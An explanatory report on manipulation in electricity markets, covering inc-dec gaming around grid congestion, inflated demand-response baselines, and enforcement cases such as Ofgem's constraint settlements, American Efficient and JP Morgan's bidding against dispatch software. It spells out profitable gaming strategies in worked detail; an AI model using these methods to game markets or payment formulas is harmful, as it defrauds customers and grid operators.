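With nodal prices, customers first pay £6,000. The operator buys 60 MWh in the north at £30 and sells it in the south at £50, which leaves £1,200 to return to customers. The plants produce the same amounts in every case. In *Congestion management in electricity networks*, Holmberg and Lazarczyk found that zonal and nodal pricing also lead to the same efficient dispatch in large markets with many producers, but that zonal pricing pays extra to producers behind a full line.

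### Earning money without running

Another northern plant, with a capacity of 10 MW and a running cost of £70/MWh, would sell nothing if it offered its output at cost. If it offers at £0, the auction accepts it and pays it the market price, which comes to £500 for the hour. The northern plants have now sold 110 MW, so the overload grows from 40 to 50 MW. If the operator switches the £70 plant off and lets the owner buy back its output at £0, the owner keeps the full £500 and can repeat this in every congested hour without running the plant.

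Competition reduces the profit but does not remove it. If the £30 plant offers £30/MWh to buy back its output, the £70 plant has to offer slightly more to be sure of stopping, and earns just under £200. This profit raises the operator's redispatch cost from £800 to about £1,000.

Owners of southern plants can do the reverse by staying out of the auction and selling to the operator during redispatch. This earns nothing while the operator can buy plenty of southern power at £50. But suppose only 50 MW of southern capacity costs £50 and the rest costs £80. The south needs 60 MW of local output, so the operator has to pay £80 for the last 10 MW, and the owners of the cheaper plants can ask almost as much. They will then refuse to sell for much less in the auction. Since the auction still needs 20 MW from the south, the price of all 120 MW rises to about £80, and customers pay about £3,600 more.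 InterGen's false shutdown notices exploited a similar need for plants at short notice.

### Why small firms can do it too

The £70 plant can earn its £200 without moving any price. Hirth and Schlecht (2020), in *Market-Based Redispatch in Zonal Electricity Markets*, modelled a single price zone followed by a local redispatch market and found that inc-dec gaming is profitable even under perfect competition. A small firm takes both prices as given, sells at £50, buys back at £30 and keeps the difference. Hirth and Schlecht attribute the gaming to inconsistent market design, because location affects the price in the redispatch market but not in the zonal market. Breaking up large firms would not stop the gaming, and a test for pivotal suppliers would not detect it.

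The profit also encourages companies to build plants in the wrong place. A plant that costs £70/MWh would earn nothing in the south, where cheaper capacity is available, but behind the line it would earn money whenever the line is congested.

A grid controller's main difficulty is that the size of the overload depends on the offers. *(Machine) Learning from the COVID-19 Lockdown about Electricity Market Performance* (2022), a study of Italy, attributes the need for redispatch to owners' day-ahead offers. A world model built from past overloads might allow for a 40 MW overload when the real one is 50 MW. The operator also has fewer options close to delivery, and Holmberg warns that unexpectedly large corrections could increase the risk of blackouts.

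Gaming is riskier when congestion is hard to predict. If the line can carry all 110 MW, the £70 plant has to deliver power that it sold for £50, and loses £200. With a buy-back price of £30, the plant needs a more than 50 per cent chance of congestion to profit on average, and an expected penalty of £100 an hour would raise that threshold to 75 per cent. With a buy-back price of £0 and no penalty, a 29 per cent chance is enough. The owner may be able to limit its loss by buying replacement power before delivery.

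Ehrhart, Eicke and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Management Games in Electricity Markets*, modeled uncertain congestion and firms that do not know their competitors' costs. Gaming remained rational even with strong competition, and none of the seven variations they studied eliminated it. This is good evidence that the incentive is robust, but a theoretical model cannot show how many firms act on it.

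### The record in California, Scotland and Denmark

Palovic, Brandstätt and colleagues (2022) reviewed international experience with market-based redispatch in *Strategisches Verhalten bei marktbasiertem Redispatch* and concluded that market power had caused most of the problems.

California's original market had large zones and relied on firms' own offers to relieve congestion inside them. Enron used strategies resembling inc-dec gaming from May 1999, as well as circular schedules such as Death Star. After the crisis, California ISO attributed most of its costs for congestion within zones to bottlenecks that firms had created deliberately. However, the firms it described could do this because they had no local competitors, and it never separated the cost of gaming from the cost of market power. From 2003 it replaced suspicious offers with reference prices, and in 2009 it introduced nodal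 pricing.

Hertie School's *EU proposal on overloaded power lines would invite gaming* reports Hirth and Schlecht's view that gaming contributed to the 2000–2001 crisis. Palovic and colleagues disagree and mainly blame the utilities' exposure to spot prices. The size of any contribution from gaming remains unknown.

The figures are clearer for Britain, where the Scottish border became the system's worst bottleneck after Scotland joined the English and Welsh market in 2005. Ofgem estimated that strategic behaviour by Scottish generators accounted for about £125 million of the £238 million spent on redispatch in 2008 and 2009. Generators used local market power to charge excessive prices for turning plants down, which cost £106–115 million. Inc-dec gaming, in which they ran plants or kept them idle against their normal economics, cost £19–36 million, between a sixth and a third as much.

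Operators estimated that gaming by consumers at the Danish-German border came to 30–50 GWh in 2018, less than 5 per cent of the power the operators traded through Danish offers to relieve congestion there. They apparently lacked the data to check generators for gaming.

This is a fair reason to think local market power was the larger problem in the past. But the record probably understates gaming by small firms, because a low offer from a plant that never runs attracts less attention than an extreme price. Conditions have also changed since 2009. By 2020 the operator was curtailing 18 per cent of Scottish wind output, according to Holmberg, and firms can easily predict congestion that recurs whenever it is windy.

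### Paying costs instead of offers

In 2019 the European Union made market-based redispatch the default, partly so that batteries and flexible customers could take part. Germany refused in 2020, citing the risk of inc-dec gaming, and kept a cost-based system. *Zonal vs. Nodal Pricing* (2024) explains that this system covers a plant's extra costs or lost profits, so redispatch leaves its owner no better or worse off.

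Under such a rule, the £70 plant would sell at £50, pay back the £70/MWh it saved by not running, and lose £200. The rule works only if the operator knows the plant's cost. If the owner convinced the operator that the plant cost only £40/MWh to run, it would still earn £100.

Palovic and colleagues thought Germany was wrong to rule out a redispatch market, partly because costs are harder to estimate for a battery or a factory than for a gas plant. They argued that monitoring and penalties had contained gaming elsewhere. Holmberg, however, cites an estimate that gaming would increase German redispatch volumes by 300–700 per cent under a market-based system. *Congestion Management & System Operation*, by the consultancy Neon, describes a possible compromise. Neon has been helping two German operators refine auction and compensation rules for flexible demand.

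Neither payment method removes the bottleneck. Germany spent €2.8 billion on redispatch and similar measures in 2022, despite its cost-based system. Italy, which pays market prices, reduced its costs from about €1.5 billion in 2020 to €63 million in 2022. According to Holmberg, Italy installed equipment at critical points, used existing lines more fully, improved its forecasts and revised its zones. Because less redispatch was needed, firms had less to gain from gaming, which reduced the need further.

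### Ofgem's constraint cases

Ofgem introduced the Transmission Constraint Licence Condition in 2012. It originally banned generators from creating or worsening a constraint through uneconomic decisions about which plants to run, and from obtaining excessive payments for reducing output. In 2017 Ofgem dropped the ban on creating constraints because it thought newer rules on market manipulation were sufficient.

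Hertie School describes the condition as basically equivalent to cost-based redispatch. Applied that strictly, it would remove the £70 plant's profit by making the plant pay £70/MWh to buy back its output. In practice the limit is less definite, since Ofgem (2024) says its assessments depend on the circumstances of each case and its analytical methods may vary.

Energy Live News' *Wind farm hit with £33m fine for market breach* (2024) counts five actions between the start of 2023 and May 2024, with payments of about £78 million in total:

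- Drax agreed to pay £6.1 million for excessive prices at its Cruachan pumped-storage station between January 2019 and July 2022, as Energy Live News' *Drax agrees to pay £6.1m for breaching generation licence* (2023) reports.
- Ofgem proposed that SSE pay £9.78 million over its Foyers pumped-storage station, according to Modern Power Systems' *SSE Generation fined after Ofgem investigation*.
- Power Technology's *Ofgem calls for electricity generator to pay £23.6m fine* covers a proposed £23.63 million penalty for EP SHB, owner of the South Humber Bank gas plant, over its prices in 2019–2021.
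- Dorenell, a wind farm, agreed to pay £5.53 million, according to Ofgem's *Compliance of Dorenell Windfarm Limited with the TCLC*.
- Beatrice, a wind farm off the north-east coast of Scotland, agreed to pay £33.14 million. BBC's *Wind farm operators agree to pay £33m for excessive charging* describes this as the largest payment Ofgem had ordered into its redress fund.

The South Humber Bank case shows how much power over price a network limit can give one plant. Utility Week reports Ofgem's view that the operator had "little choice" but to accept the plant's offers to reduce output. The operator accepted more of these offers from the plant than from any other generator in Great Britain, although the terms were much worse than those of most gas plants. The company said it had not known that the operator was accepting them because of a constraint, and Ofgem found no evidence that the company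 had intended to break the rules.

Wind farms can also profit by overstating their expected output, because the operator pays for a reduction measured against the farm's own forecast. If a farm that could produce 100 MW forecasts 126 MW and then shuts down, it collects payment for cutting 26 MW it could not have produced. An investigation reported by Energy Voice found that Dorenell overstated its forecasts by around 26 per cent from 2018 to June 2023. Bloomberg's *UK Wind Farm to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules* puts Beatrice's overstatement at 6–10 per cent over 11 months. Ofgem's settlements with the two farms concerned their prices, so they do not confirm these findings.

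In April 2025 Ofgem opened an investigation into prices at another Scottish wind farm, Moray East (Martinez, 2025, *Ofgem Opens Inquiry Into Moray East Wind Farm Over Grid Constraint Pricing*).

### Britain keeps a single price

Splitting Britain into zones would have let prices differ across its main bottlenecks, but the government decided in July 2025 to keep a single national market, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains. The energy department's *Reformed National Pricing Delivery Plan* (DESNZ, 2026) set out the alternative the following April, combining incentives to build plants in better places with measures to reduce constraint costs and reforms to balancing.

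Freeths' *Reformed National Pricing Plan* lists a scheme to pay customers for using more power when the network is constrained and a proposal for the operator to trade more before the market closes. Trading earlier would give the operator more plants to choose from, but firms could learn to anticipate those trades too.

Estimates of constraint costs in 2024–25 range from £1.34 billion, in Argus Media's *UK unveils plans to cut power constraint costs* (2026), to £1.9 billion, according to Citizens Advice. Argus attributes about two-thirds of its figure to gas plants that replaced curtailed wind. It reports that the annual cost could peak at around £7 billion in 2030–31 without new action, and that the government expects its plan to cut that by up to £1 billion. Most of these costs would arise even if all generators made honest offers, because someone has to pay for replacement power when a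 line is full.

A single price can also weaken security without any gaming. In November 2026 the operator issued notices of thin supply margins on three consecutive days, although Britain as a whole had a margin of 7–8 GW. IBTimes UK's *Great Britain Gets Three Days of Electricity Margin Notices for First Time* reports that maintenance had roughly halved the capacity of a boundary between northern and southern Scotland. Noémie Baud of the energy data company Montel said day-ahead prices were too low because they reflected wind power that could not reach customers. Higher prices would probably have reduced exports to the continent. Media Drum World's *Britain’s grid paid record sums to switch wind off and gas on* (2026) gives estimates of £60 million and £73 million for the cost of balancing on 26 November, but warns that trackers count these costs differently.

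### What nodal pricing removes and what it leaves

Nodal pricing would end the £70 plant's profit. If the owner still offered at £0, the plant would have to run and would lose £400 an hour, because it would receive only the northern price of £30.

The larger northern plant would still have local market power. With no northern competitor, its owner could offer at just under £50 instead of £30, still sell 60 MW, and earn almost £1,200 that the operator would otherwise return to customers. A single owner of all the southern plants could do more damage, raising the southern price from £50 to a limit of £150/MWh, because customers need 60 MW from the south at any price. Nodal markets in the United States therefore also cap or replace some offers, although those rules did not prevent all abuse in PJM.

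Nodal prices also reflect only the limits included in the calculation. Holmberg points out that US day-ahead markets normally leave out voltage, so firms might still game voltage limits. He also warns that smaller zones can reduce forward trading, make investment riskier and create regional price differences that are hard to accept politically. Less forward trading could make market power worse.

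## How can customers be paid for reductions that never happened?

Electricity customers can profit by overstating their normal consumption, much as a wind farm can by overstating its forecast. In demand response, an operator pays customers to use less when supply is short, because a 5 MW cut in consumption helps balance the grid as much as 5 MW of extra generation. Factories and large buildings take part directly or through an aggregator, a company that signs up many customers and sells their combined reductions.

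The operator pays customers for the difference between their metered consumption and what they would otherwise have used. What they would have used has to be estimated, and this estimate is called the baseline.

### Working out a baseline

A common method averages the customer's load in the same hour of the last N similar days, leaving out days when the operator called for reductions:

b = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N)/N, and payment = p(b − q).

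Here q is consumption during the event and p is the price per megawatt-hour of reduction. Suppose N is 10, p is £500, and a factory normally uses 10 MW. If it cuts its load to 5 MW for a one-hour event, it earns £2,500. If it uses 15 MW at the same hour on each of the ten baseline days, its baseline rises to 15 MW. It can then use its normal 10 MW during the event and earn the same £2,500.

Inflating the baseline takes 50 MWh of extra electricity, which costs £5,000 at £100/MWh, so the factory breaks even after two event hours and profits from the third onwards. Event days don't count towards the average, so the baseline stays inflated during a run of events.

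Many operators also adjust the baseline on the day of the event, because people use more air conditioning on a hot afternoon than on the ten days before it. This makes the estimate fairer to honest customers but cheaper to manipulate. If the factory learns of an event that morning and runs at 12 MW until the event starts, the adjustment can raise its baseline from 10 to 12 MW after a few hours of extra use.

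The operator may also count the false reduction as real capacity. Suppose demand in the four-unit example is 155 MW, including the factory's 10 MW. Losing A1 or B would leave 150 MW of generation, so the operator relies on a 5 MW cut from the factory to remain N-1 secure. If either unit fails, the factory keeps using 10 MW, the payment formula still records a 5 MW reduction, and 5 MW of demand goes unserved.

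This error comes from using two estimates of one factory's demand, 10 MW in the forecast and 15 MW in the baseline. A world model that used one figure for both would avoid the shortage, although the operator might still overpay.

### Two paper mills and a baseball stadium

Inflating a baseline is cheaper for a customer with its own generator. It can turn the generator down and buy more from the grid without using more power overall. If its own power costs £80/MWh and grid power costs £100/MWh, replacing 50 MWh of its own power with grid power costs it only £1,000 extra.

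The Rumford paper mill in Maine normally generated most of its own electricity. In 2007, according to FERC, it reduced that generation while ISO New England was setting the mill's initial baseline, then returned to normal and collected payments for the apparent reduction. The programme updated a customer's baseline only on days when it had not accepted the customer's offer, so a mill could keep its baseline from changing by offering at a low price every day to get its offers accepted. Rumford settled in 2013, paying a $10 million penalty and returning about $2.8 million.

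FERC found similar conduct at another Maine mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, and ordered it to pay a $5 million penalty and return about $379,000. FERC also fined Rumford's adviser, Competitive Energy Services, $7.5 million and the firm's managing partner, Richard Silkman, $1.25 million. Lincoln, the adviser and Silkman contested the penalties in federal court.

At Camden Yards, Baltimore's baseball stadium, the managers switched on equipment they did not need shortly before a test in which they had to show a reduction, then switched it off. The aggregator, Enerwise, paid a penalty of $780,000 and returned about $21,000 in a 2013 settlement. The case shows that a test can produce false evidence of a reduction when the customer knows about it in advance.

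The aggregator Ketchup Caddy registered customers with the Midwestern grid operator, MISO, without their knowledge. It sold reductions that those customers had never agreed to make, and did not need to manipulate a meter to do so. FERC ordered the company to pay a $25 million penalty and return about $507,000, and fined its founder, Philip Mango, $1.5 million. Foley Hoag's *What Regulators Can't See* links this case with a settlement by Voltus, another aggregator, over demand response it had not contracted.

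### American Efficient

The largest case concerned energy efficiency, where the baseline is a hypothetical appliance. PJM's capacity market pays suppliers to commit to providing power in future years. From 2009 it also accepted lasting reductions in consumption from equipment more efficient than current standards required. MISO later added a similar scheme.

American Efficient, a company in Durham, North Carolina, began selling such reductions to PJM in 2014. It bought sales records from retailers such as Home Depot, Lowe's and Walmart, estimated how much electricity the products would save, and sold the estimated savings as capacity. FERC's order of 15 April 2026 gives the example of a $10,619 refrigerator. When a customer bought one, Home Depot reported the sale and American Efficient paid the store 15 cents. American Efficient had no contract with the buyer and did not tell them that it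 was claiming the savings.

The company made the same claim for more than a billion products and sold over 20 gigawatts of capacity in 11 years. National Law Review's *FERC Imposes $1.1 Billion Penalty for Alleged ‘Brazen’ Capacity Market Fraud* (2026) reports that it received about $473 million from PJM and $15.5 million from MISO. At its peak, it accounted for more than 70 per cent of the efficiency capacity in PJM's market. Inside Climate News' *North Carolina Energy Company Accused of Fraud Files for Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that it also received a $26 million bonus for supposedly saving energy during a severe winter storm in 2022.

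Efficient refrigerators use less electricity, so some of the savings were probably real. But shoppers would have bought the refrigerators anyway, and a demand forecast based on actual consumption already reflects the savings. An operator that also counted the savings as capacity would count them twice. PJM avoided this by adding the efficiency capacity back to the amount it needed to buy, so the main harm was higher customer bills rather than a less secure grid.

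FERC found that American Efficient did not own or control the reductions it sold. It also found that the company's programme was not designed to produce savings beyond those that would have happened anyway, as the market rules required, and that the company had manipulated the market by misleading the operators. FERC ordered the company and five affiliates to return about $410 million plus interest, nearly all of it to PJM, and to pay a $722 million penalty. It said that each of the three violations justified these orders on its own.

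The company denies wrongdoing. It argued that its contracts gave it the "environmental attributes" of each product, including the right to sell the savings. FERC replied that an appliance saves nothing until someone installs it, and that the right to sell the savings arises only then and belongs to that person.

American Efficient also argued that its payments raised retailers' profits on efficient products and so encouraged them to sell more. A payment of 15 cents on a $10,619 refrigerator is unlikely to have had that effect, especially as the company neither required stores to spend the money on promotion nor checked whether sales increased. In 2021 it had told MISO that its programme differed from rebate schemes designed to encourage sales. The argument also cannot apply to the "historicals", products sold before the retailer had any agreement with the company, which made up about a third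 of the capacity it sold in one market in some years.

FERC relied partly on testimony that is open to dispute. A former policy director said the company did not believe it was causing any savings, but the company called her a "disgruntled employee", according to Inside Climate News. The historicals and the company's own statement to MISO do not depend on her account.

American Efficient's strongest defence is its claim that PJM approved its participation more than 30 times, as Carolina Journal's *Durham energy firm files bankruptcy after $1.1B FERC fraud order* reports, and that it had explained its business model to PJM in 2017, as Akin Gump's *FERC Issues Landmark Enforcement Order in American Efficient* (2026) notes. If so, PJM missed chances to ask who had caused the savings. But FERC found that the company had concealed how little it paid retailers. The company had also decided not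 to tell PJM that ISO New England had disqualified it in 2019 and MISO in 2021. Repeated approval is weak evidence that a reduction is real if the seller controls what information the operator receives.

The order is not a final court judgment. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders American Efficient to Pay $1.1 Billion* (2026) explains that FERC must go to a federal district court if a company does not pay a penalty within 60 days. The court then considers the evidence afresh. American Efficient filed for bankruptcy on 18 July 2026 with assets of $1–10 million and liabilities of about $1.4 billion. Carolina Journal found no sign by 22 July that FERC had started the court case. A separate lawsuit, in which the company argues that FERC's process violates its right to a jury, was unresolved.

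PJM asked the bankruptcy court in August to replace the company's management with a trustee (Stretto, *American Efficient*, 2026). In October the judge rejected the company's request to sanction PJM over $800,000 in interest (Geoghegan, *Grid Operator Defeats American Efficient's Ch. 11 Sanction Bid*, 2026). Customers may therefore recover only a small part of what they paid.

PJM has since excluded energy efficiency from its capacity auctions. FERC approved the exclusion in November 2024, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2026. Affirmed Energy, an affiliate, has asked the Supreme Court for more time to challenge it (*Application for Extension of Time to File Petition*, 2026). The exclusion prevents this kind of abuse, but it also shuts out companies whose programmes do reduce demand.

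### Why paying for reductions rewards a high baseline

Hung-po Chao, an economist then at ISO New England, described the underlying problem in *Demand Response in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2011). A customer that cuts consumption already saves the retail price. If the operator also pays it the full wholesale price, the customer gains both. With a retail price of £100 per megawatt-hour and a wholesale price of £500, the customer gains £600 for each megawatt-hour it cuts, so it would give up production worth £590 to save electricity worth £500.

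The second problem is the baseline itself. On a baseline day, let v′ be the value to the customer of one more megawatt-hour. Using it costs r − v′ on balance and raises the baseline by 1/N. If M event hours follow at price p, inflating the baseline pays when

Mp/N > r − v′.

For a factory that wastes the extra electricity, v′ is zero and M must exceed 2, as in the earlier example. But an honest customer already uses electricity up to the point where another megawatt-hour is worth about what it costs. For the first small increase, r − v′ is therefore close to zero, and even a slight chance of an event makes it worthwhile to inflate the baseline a little. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (2020) cites earlier models that also found manipulation rational, though it describes one of them as too simple to represent real programmes.

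Chao favoured baselines set by contract, so that customers would buy electricity before they could sell it back. If the factory buys 15 MW in advance and uses 10 MW, it can sell the other 5 MW. Someone has agreed to supply that 5 MW, so the operator can use it elsewhere. If no shortage occurs, the factory must sell its surplus at an ordinary price and may lose money.

*Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs* (Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues, 2017) proposes asking customers to report their own baselines and how much they value electricity. The aggregator calls on each customer only with some probability and pays those it calls for reductions from the reported baseline. The paper proves that honest reporting is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each customer whatever the others do.

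A simplified example shows why the probability of being called matters. Suppose that customers who are not called must consume what they reported or pay a heavy penalty. A customer who overstates by 1 MWh earns an extra p if the aggregator calls them, which happens with probability π. Otherwise, they have to use an extra megawatt-hour at a net cost of c. Overstating loses money on average when πp < (1 − π)c. If p is £500 and c is £100, the aggregator must call each customer less than one time in six to make overstating unprofitable.

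Such schemes assume that customers can predict their own consumption, which is easier for a factory with a production schedule than for a household. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation* argues that reporting may be burdensome enough to put customers off. A simpler scheme, in *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism* (2019), led to much less baseline inflation than California ISO's averaging method but did not eliminate it.

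The proof by Muthirayan and colleagues also concerns what customers tell the aggregator. At Ketchup Caddy, the aggregator itself made the false claims, and FERC found that American Efficient did the same. Honest customers could not have prevented the false claims in either case.

### Batteries, cars and heat pumps

None of these cases involved a large fleet of automated home devices, so there is little direct evidence of how their owners or aggregators would behave. The costs suggest that manipulation would be easier. A battery can charge during the baseline hours and use the electricity later, losing only a fraction in storage. If that loss is 10 per cent, a thousand home batteries of 5 kW each could create the factory's false 5 MW for £500.

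| Who inflates the baseline by 5 MW | Net cost per extra MWh (£) | Cost over ten days (£) | Event hours needed to profit | Honest reporting pays if called less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory that wastes the power | 100 | 5,000 | 3 | 17% of the time |
| Factory with its own generator | 20 | 1,000 | 1 | 4% of the time |
| Battery fleet | 10 | 500 | 1 | 2% of the time |

The last column applies the simplified reporting scheme. Honesty would be profitable if batteries were called less than 2 per cent of the time, but they would then be almost useless to the operator. Software can also do the charging without the household noticing, whereas a factory manager has to arrange it with staff.

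An aggregator can profit without changing anyone's behaviour. Suppose a formula overstates normal consumption by 0.5 kW in each of 5,000 homes and understates it by the same amount in another 5,000. The errors cancel across all 10,000 homes, but if the aggregator enrols only the first group, it can sell a 2.5 MW reduction that does not exist. An audit of individual meters would find nothing wrong, because each household's data would be genuine. Comparing the enrolled homes with similar homes chosen at random could reveal the bias, if the aggregator did not choose the comparison group.

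Combining many homes also gives less protection against baseline errors than it seems to, because weather, shared tariffs and common software are likely to make the errors correlated. If the errors of 10,000 homes are independent and typically about 1 kW each, the total error is typically about 0.1 MW. With a correlation of only 0.1 between each pair of homes, it is about 3.2 MW, so a safety proof that assumed independence could understate the error by a factor of about 30.

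Devices can also change their demand together after an event. If 10,000 cars that can each draw 7 kW all resume charging at the same moment, demand jumps by 70 MW, more than the loss of the largest unit in the four-unit example. Staggered restarts would prevent this, but the operator needs to know that the aggregator uses them. Controllers that learn to coordinate devices may synchronize them in this way without anyone intending it.

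A firm service level avoids part of the baseline problem. The customer promises to reduce its consumption to a fixed level, F, instead of by a certain amount, so a meter reading shows whether q ≤ F. In November 2025 FERC accepted stricter testing of demand resources in MISO, including those with a firm service level, according to Troutman Energy Report. If the factory promises to use no more than 10 MW, a world model that includes this limit correctly shows that the operator still has to serve all 155 MW. But the operator needs an estimate of normal consumption to value the promise, and the factory can still profit by raising that estimate.

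## How do regulators define and punish manipulation?

FERC relied on a general ban on manipulation to punish the Rumford paper mill, although at least part of the mill's conduct broke no specific market rule. Such bans must cover schemes that nobody foresaw when writing the market rules, and American and European law do this differently.

### Fraud in America, misleading signals in Europe

Congress added section 222 to the Federal Power Act in 2005, after Enron's schemes. As printed in the U.S. Code's *Prohibition of energy market manipulation* (2015), it bans any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with buying or selling electricity or transmission. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), which settled its case against JP Morgan, sets out the three elements of the rule that applies this ban:

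- the firm used a fraudulent scheme, made a material misrepresentation or omission, or did something that operates as a fraud;
- it acted with scienter, the legal term for intent or a similarly guilty state of mind;
- its conduct was connected with a purchase or sale of electricity that FERC regulates.

A firm can break this rule without making a false statement. FERC has avoided publishing a complete list of banned practices, because a list would let it pursue only "last year's misconduct".

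Article 5 of REMIT, the European Union's 2011 regulation on wholesale energy markets, covers conduct that is likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secures a price at an artificial level.

Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court applied this definition to the state utility NEK on 4 November 2026. According to the regulator's account in Darik News, NEK and five other companies made three kinds of suspicious trade between February and June 2019. In 208 trades, they bought and sold within 20–24 seconds at €41.70/MWh, which left ownership and risk essentially unchanged. In others, companies bought power a day ahead and then sold the same quantities to NEK at a higher price. The court accepted the exact match in quantities as indirect proof of coordination. It held that the regulator did not have to prove intent or an actual distortion of the market,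 and that NEK had not shown a legitimate reason for its trades. 24 Chasa reports that the ruling overturned NEK's 2024 acquittal and upheld a fine of €319,607.

Matched trades would also be good evidence of intent, so an American regulator might have reached the same result. A mistake in Finland shows the difference more clearly. In November 2023 a human error at the trading company Kinect Energy Sweden multiplied a wind farm's forecast by a thousand, according to Suomenmaa's *Onko tässä mennyt kilowatit ja megawatit sekaisin?*. Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* reports that Kinect offered power equal to at least half of Finland's consumption. The resulting price averaged −€203/MWh, against a Nordic average of about €35, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023). Fingrid, the Finnish grid operator, planned to buy power during the day to keep the system secure,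 because much of what Kinect had sold did not exist.

Kinect had no apparent motive, since at a negative price it had to pay buyers to take the power. Finland's Energy Authority still concluded in December 2025 that the offer was manipulation. In 2026 it proposed a penalty of €9.25 million. ERR's *Soome regulaator nõuab energiafirmalt turumanipulatsiooni eest trahvi* puts this at 5.5 per cent of the company's 2023 turnover, where the maximum is 10 per cent. MTV Uutiset reports that the case goes to the Market Court, and the press had reported no ruling by early December 2026.

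Other European regulators take a similar view. Lithuania's regulator fined the national grid operator, Litgrid, €21,500 for a mistaken sell order in 2022 (Aviv, 2026, *REMIT fine in Lithuania*). Energy Trading Regulation's *REMIT Fine in Finland* describes an emerging practice of treating such errors as potential manipulation. An honest mistake would not meet the scienter requirement in FERC's rule, though it might break other rules.

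The European approach suits grid security, because Fingrid faced the same shortfall whether or not Kinect meant to cause it. But it also makes the number of REMIT fines a poor measure of how often firms manipulate the market on purpose.

### How JP Morgan bid against the dispatch software

In 2010 a JP Morgan subsidiary controlled two gas-fired units in southern California, Huntington Beach 3 and 4. Unit 3 cost about $45/MWh to run at its lowest output, while the day-ahead price averaged $30–35. The units rarely ran and lost money after rent. In September they became highly profitable, although they were no cheaper to run.

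The profit came from make-whole payments. When California ISO's software commits a plant (schedules it to run) and market revenue does not cover the costs in the plant's offer, the operator pays the difference. This protects owners who could not otherwise recover their start-up costs. But the payment depends on the costs the owner offers, which can exceed its real costs. FERC describes how JP Morgan took advantage of this:

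1. It priced the energy at unit 3's minimum output at about $90/MWh, twice the estimated cost and the most the rules allowed.
2. It offered all output above the minimum at −$30/MWh, which meant paying the operator to take it.
3. The software considered the offer as a whole. If the minimum is 91 MW and another 130 MW is on offer at −$30, the average price is (91 × 90 − 130 × 30)/221, or about $19/MWh. This looked cheap, so the software committed the unit.
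4. In the real-time market, JP Morgan offered slightly above the market price. The software often turned the unit back down to its minimum, and JP Morgan bought back the extra power it had sold.
5. Running at the minimum set one factor in the make-whole formula to zero. California ISO then paid the full $90/MWh for the minimum output, and JP Morgan also kept its market revenue for the same energy.

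| | Unit 4 on 22 September 2010 ($) | Both units, September 2010 to March 2011 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Market revenue | 71,962 | 21.9 |
| Gas and operating costs | 106,567 | 29.5 |
| Make-whole payments | 159,987 | 34.6 |
| Profit before rent | 125,382 | 27.0 |

In October 2010, JP Morgan's staff projected profits of $1.5–2.0 billion by 2018 if the strategy worked for all the firm's Californian plants. The units were available and could follow their schedules, so a verifier that checked only physical limits would not have rejected them.

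Other strategies exploited the constraints that make a schedule physically realistic. In one, JP Morgan offered power from a generating unit at −$30/MWh late in the evening. Once the software had committed the unit, the firm asked for $999/MWh from midnight to 2 a.m., when the market price was about $12. The unit could reduce its output only gradually, so the software had to keep buying from it. If a unit was running at 300 MW at midnight and produced 200 MWh in the first hour and 100 MWh in the second, it would earn about $300,000, instead of $3,600 at the market price.

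In another strategy, JP Morgan sold reserve services at $1, then priced its real-time energy at $999, which led the software to turn the plants down too far to provide those services. Dispatchers had to order the plants back up by hand and pay $999/MWh.

In Michigan, the firm changed a plant's declared minimum run time from 4 to 20 hours after MISO had already scheduled it for the last four hours of the previous day. The change would have earned the firm about $2.5 million on $123,000 of gas if a MISO operator had not intervened.

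FERC's enforcement staff found that JP Morgan tested its bidding strategies, read the operators' daily reports and could usually predict how the software would respond. Market monitors in both regions referred the bidding to FERC, and the operators changed their rules five times in response. Even so, JP Morgan began 10 of its 12 strategies during the investigation.

In July 2013 JP Morgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and return $125 million. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied the violations. The deception is less obvious than InterGen's false notifications, because California ISO could read every offer and many were within its limits. FERC's staff argued that the offers "falsely appeared economic" to the software and that JP Morgan expected them to lose money at market prices. This argument is persuasive for the Huntington Beach strategy, since the only plausible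 reason to lose money every day was to collect the make-whole payments.

Operators can sometimes recover money without proving intent. California ISO found a flaw in its make-whole formula in 2011 and recalculated past payments, through which it expected to recover $52 million, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013).

### Losing money in one market to profit in another

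FERC's cases against Constellation and Barclays concerned trading that moved a price in one market to benefit financial positions in another. The electricity traded in such a scheme can all be real. For example, a firm might lose £2 per MWh on 1,000 MWh of electricity and thereby raise a price index by £0.50 per MWh. If it also holds financial contracts on 10,000 MWh that pay out when the index rises, it loses £2,000 on the electricity and gains £5,000 on the contracts.

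In a recent gas case, Green Plains sold gas in Michigan at a loss or for almost no profit to benefit its financial positions, according to FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2025* (2025). The company settled without admitting a violation. For two years, it may not trade at that location on the days that set the monthly price index while it holds a related financial position.

Competition law covers agreements between owners. Danish authorities found that 49 plants had let one company, Effekthandel, set their prices in reserve auctions from September 2019 to at least August 2022. Each plant's offer might have looked reasonable on its own. B.T.'s *Energinet kræver erstatning efter kraftvarmeværkers priskoordinering* (2026) reports that the grid operator is claiming about DKK 150 million in compensation.

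### Does enforcement deter?

Manipulation can be profitable on average even if a firm that is caught must return its gain, G, and pay a penalty, F, as InterGen did. This happens when the chance of being caught is below G/(G + F). The table uses the amount returned as an estimate of G.

| Case | Returned | Penalty | Profitable if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan, 2013 | $125 million | $285 million | 30% |
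| Energi Danmark, 2018 | DKK 354,000 | DKK 750,000 | 32% |
| Green Plains, 2025 | $19,069 | $927,900 | 2% |
| Austrian balancing provider, 2026 | €200,000 | €200,000 | 50% |

Nobody knows the chance of being caught, because undetected schemes leave no record. The Danish figures come from the Danish Utility Regulator's *Energi Danmark pays fine for manipulation with the electricity market*. ACER, the EU agency that coordinates energy regulators, announced a later manipulation fine against Energi Danmark in *REMIT breach* (2025).

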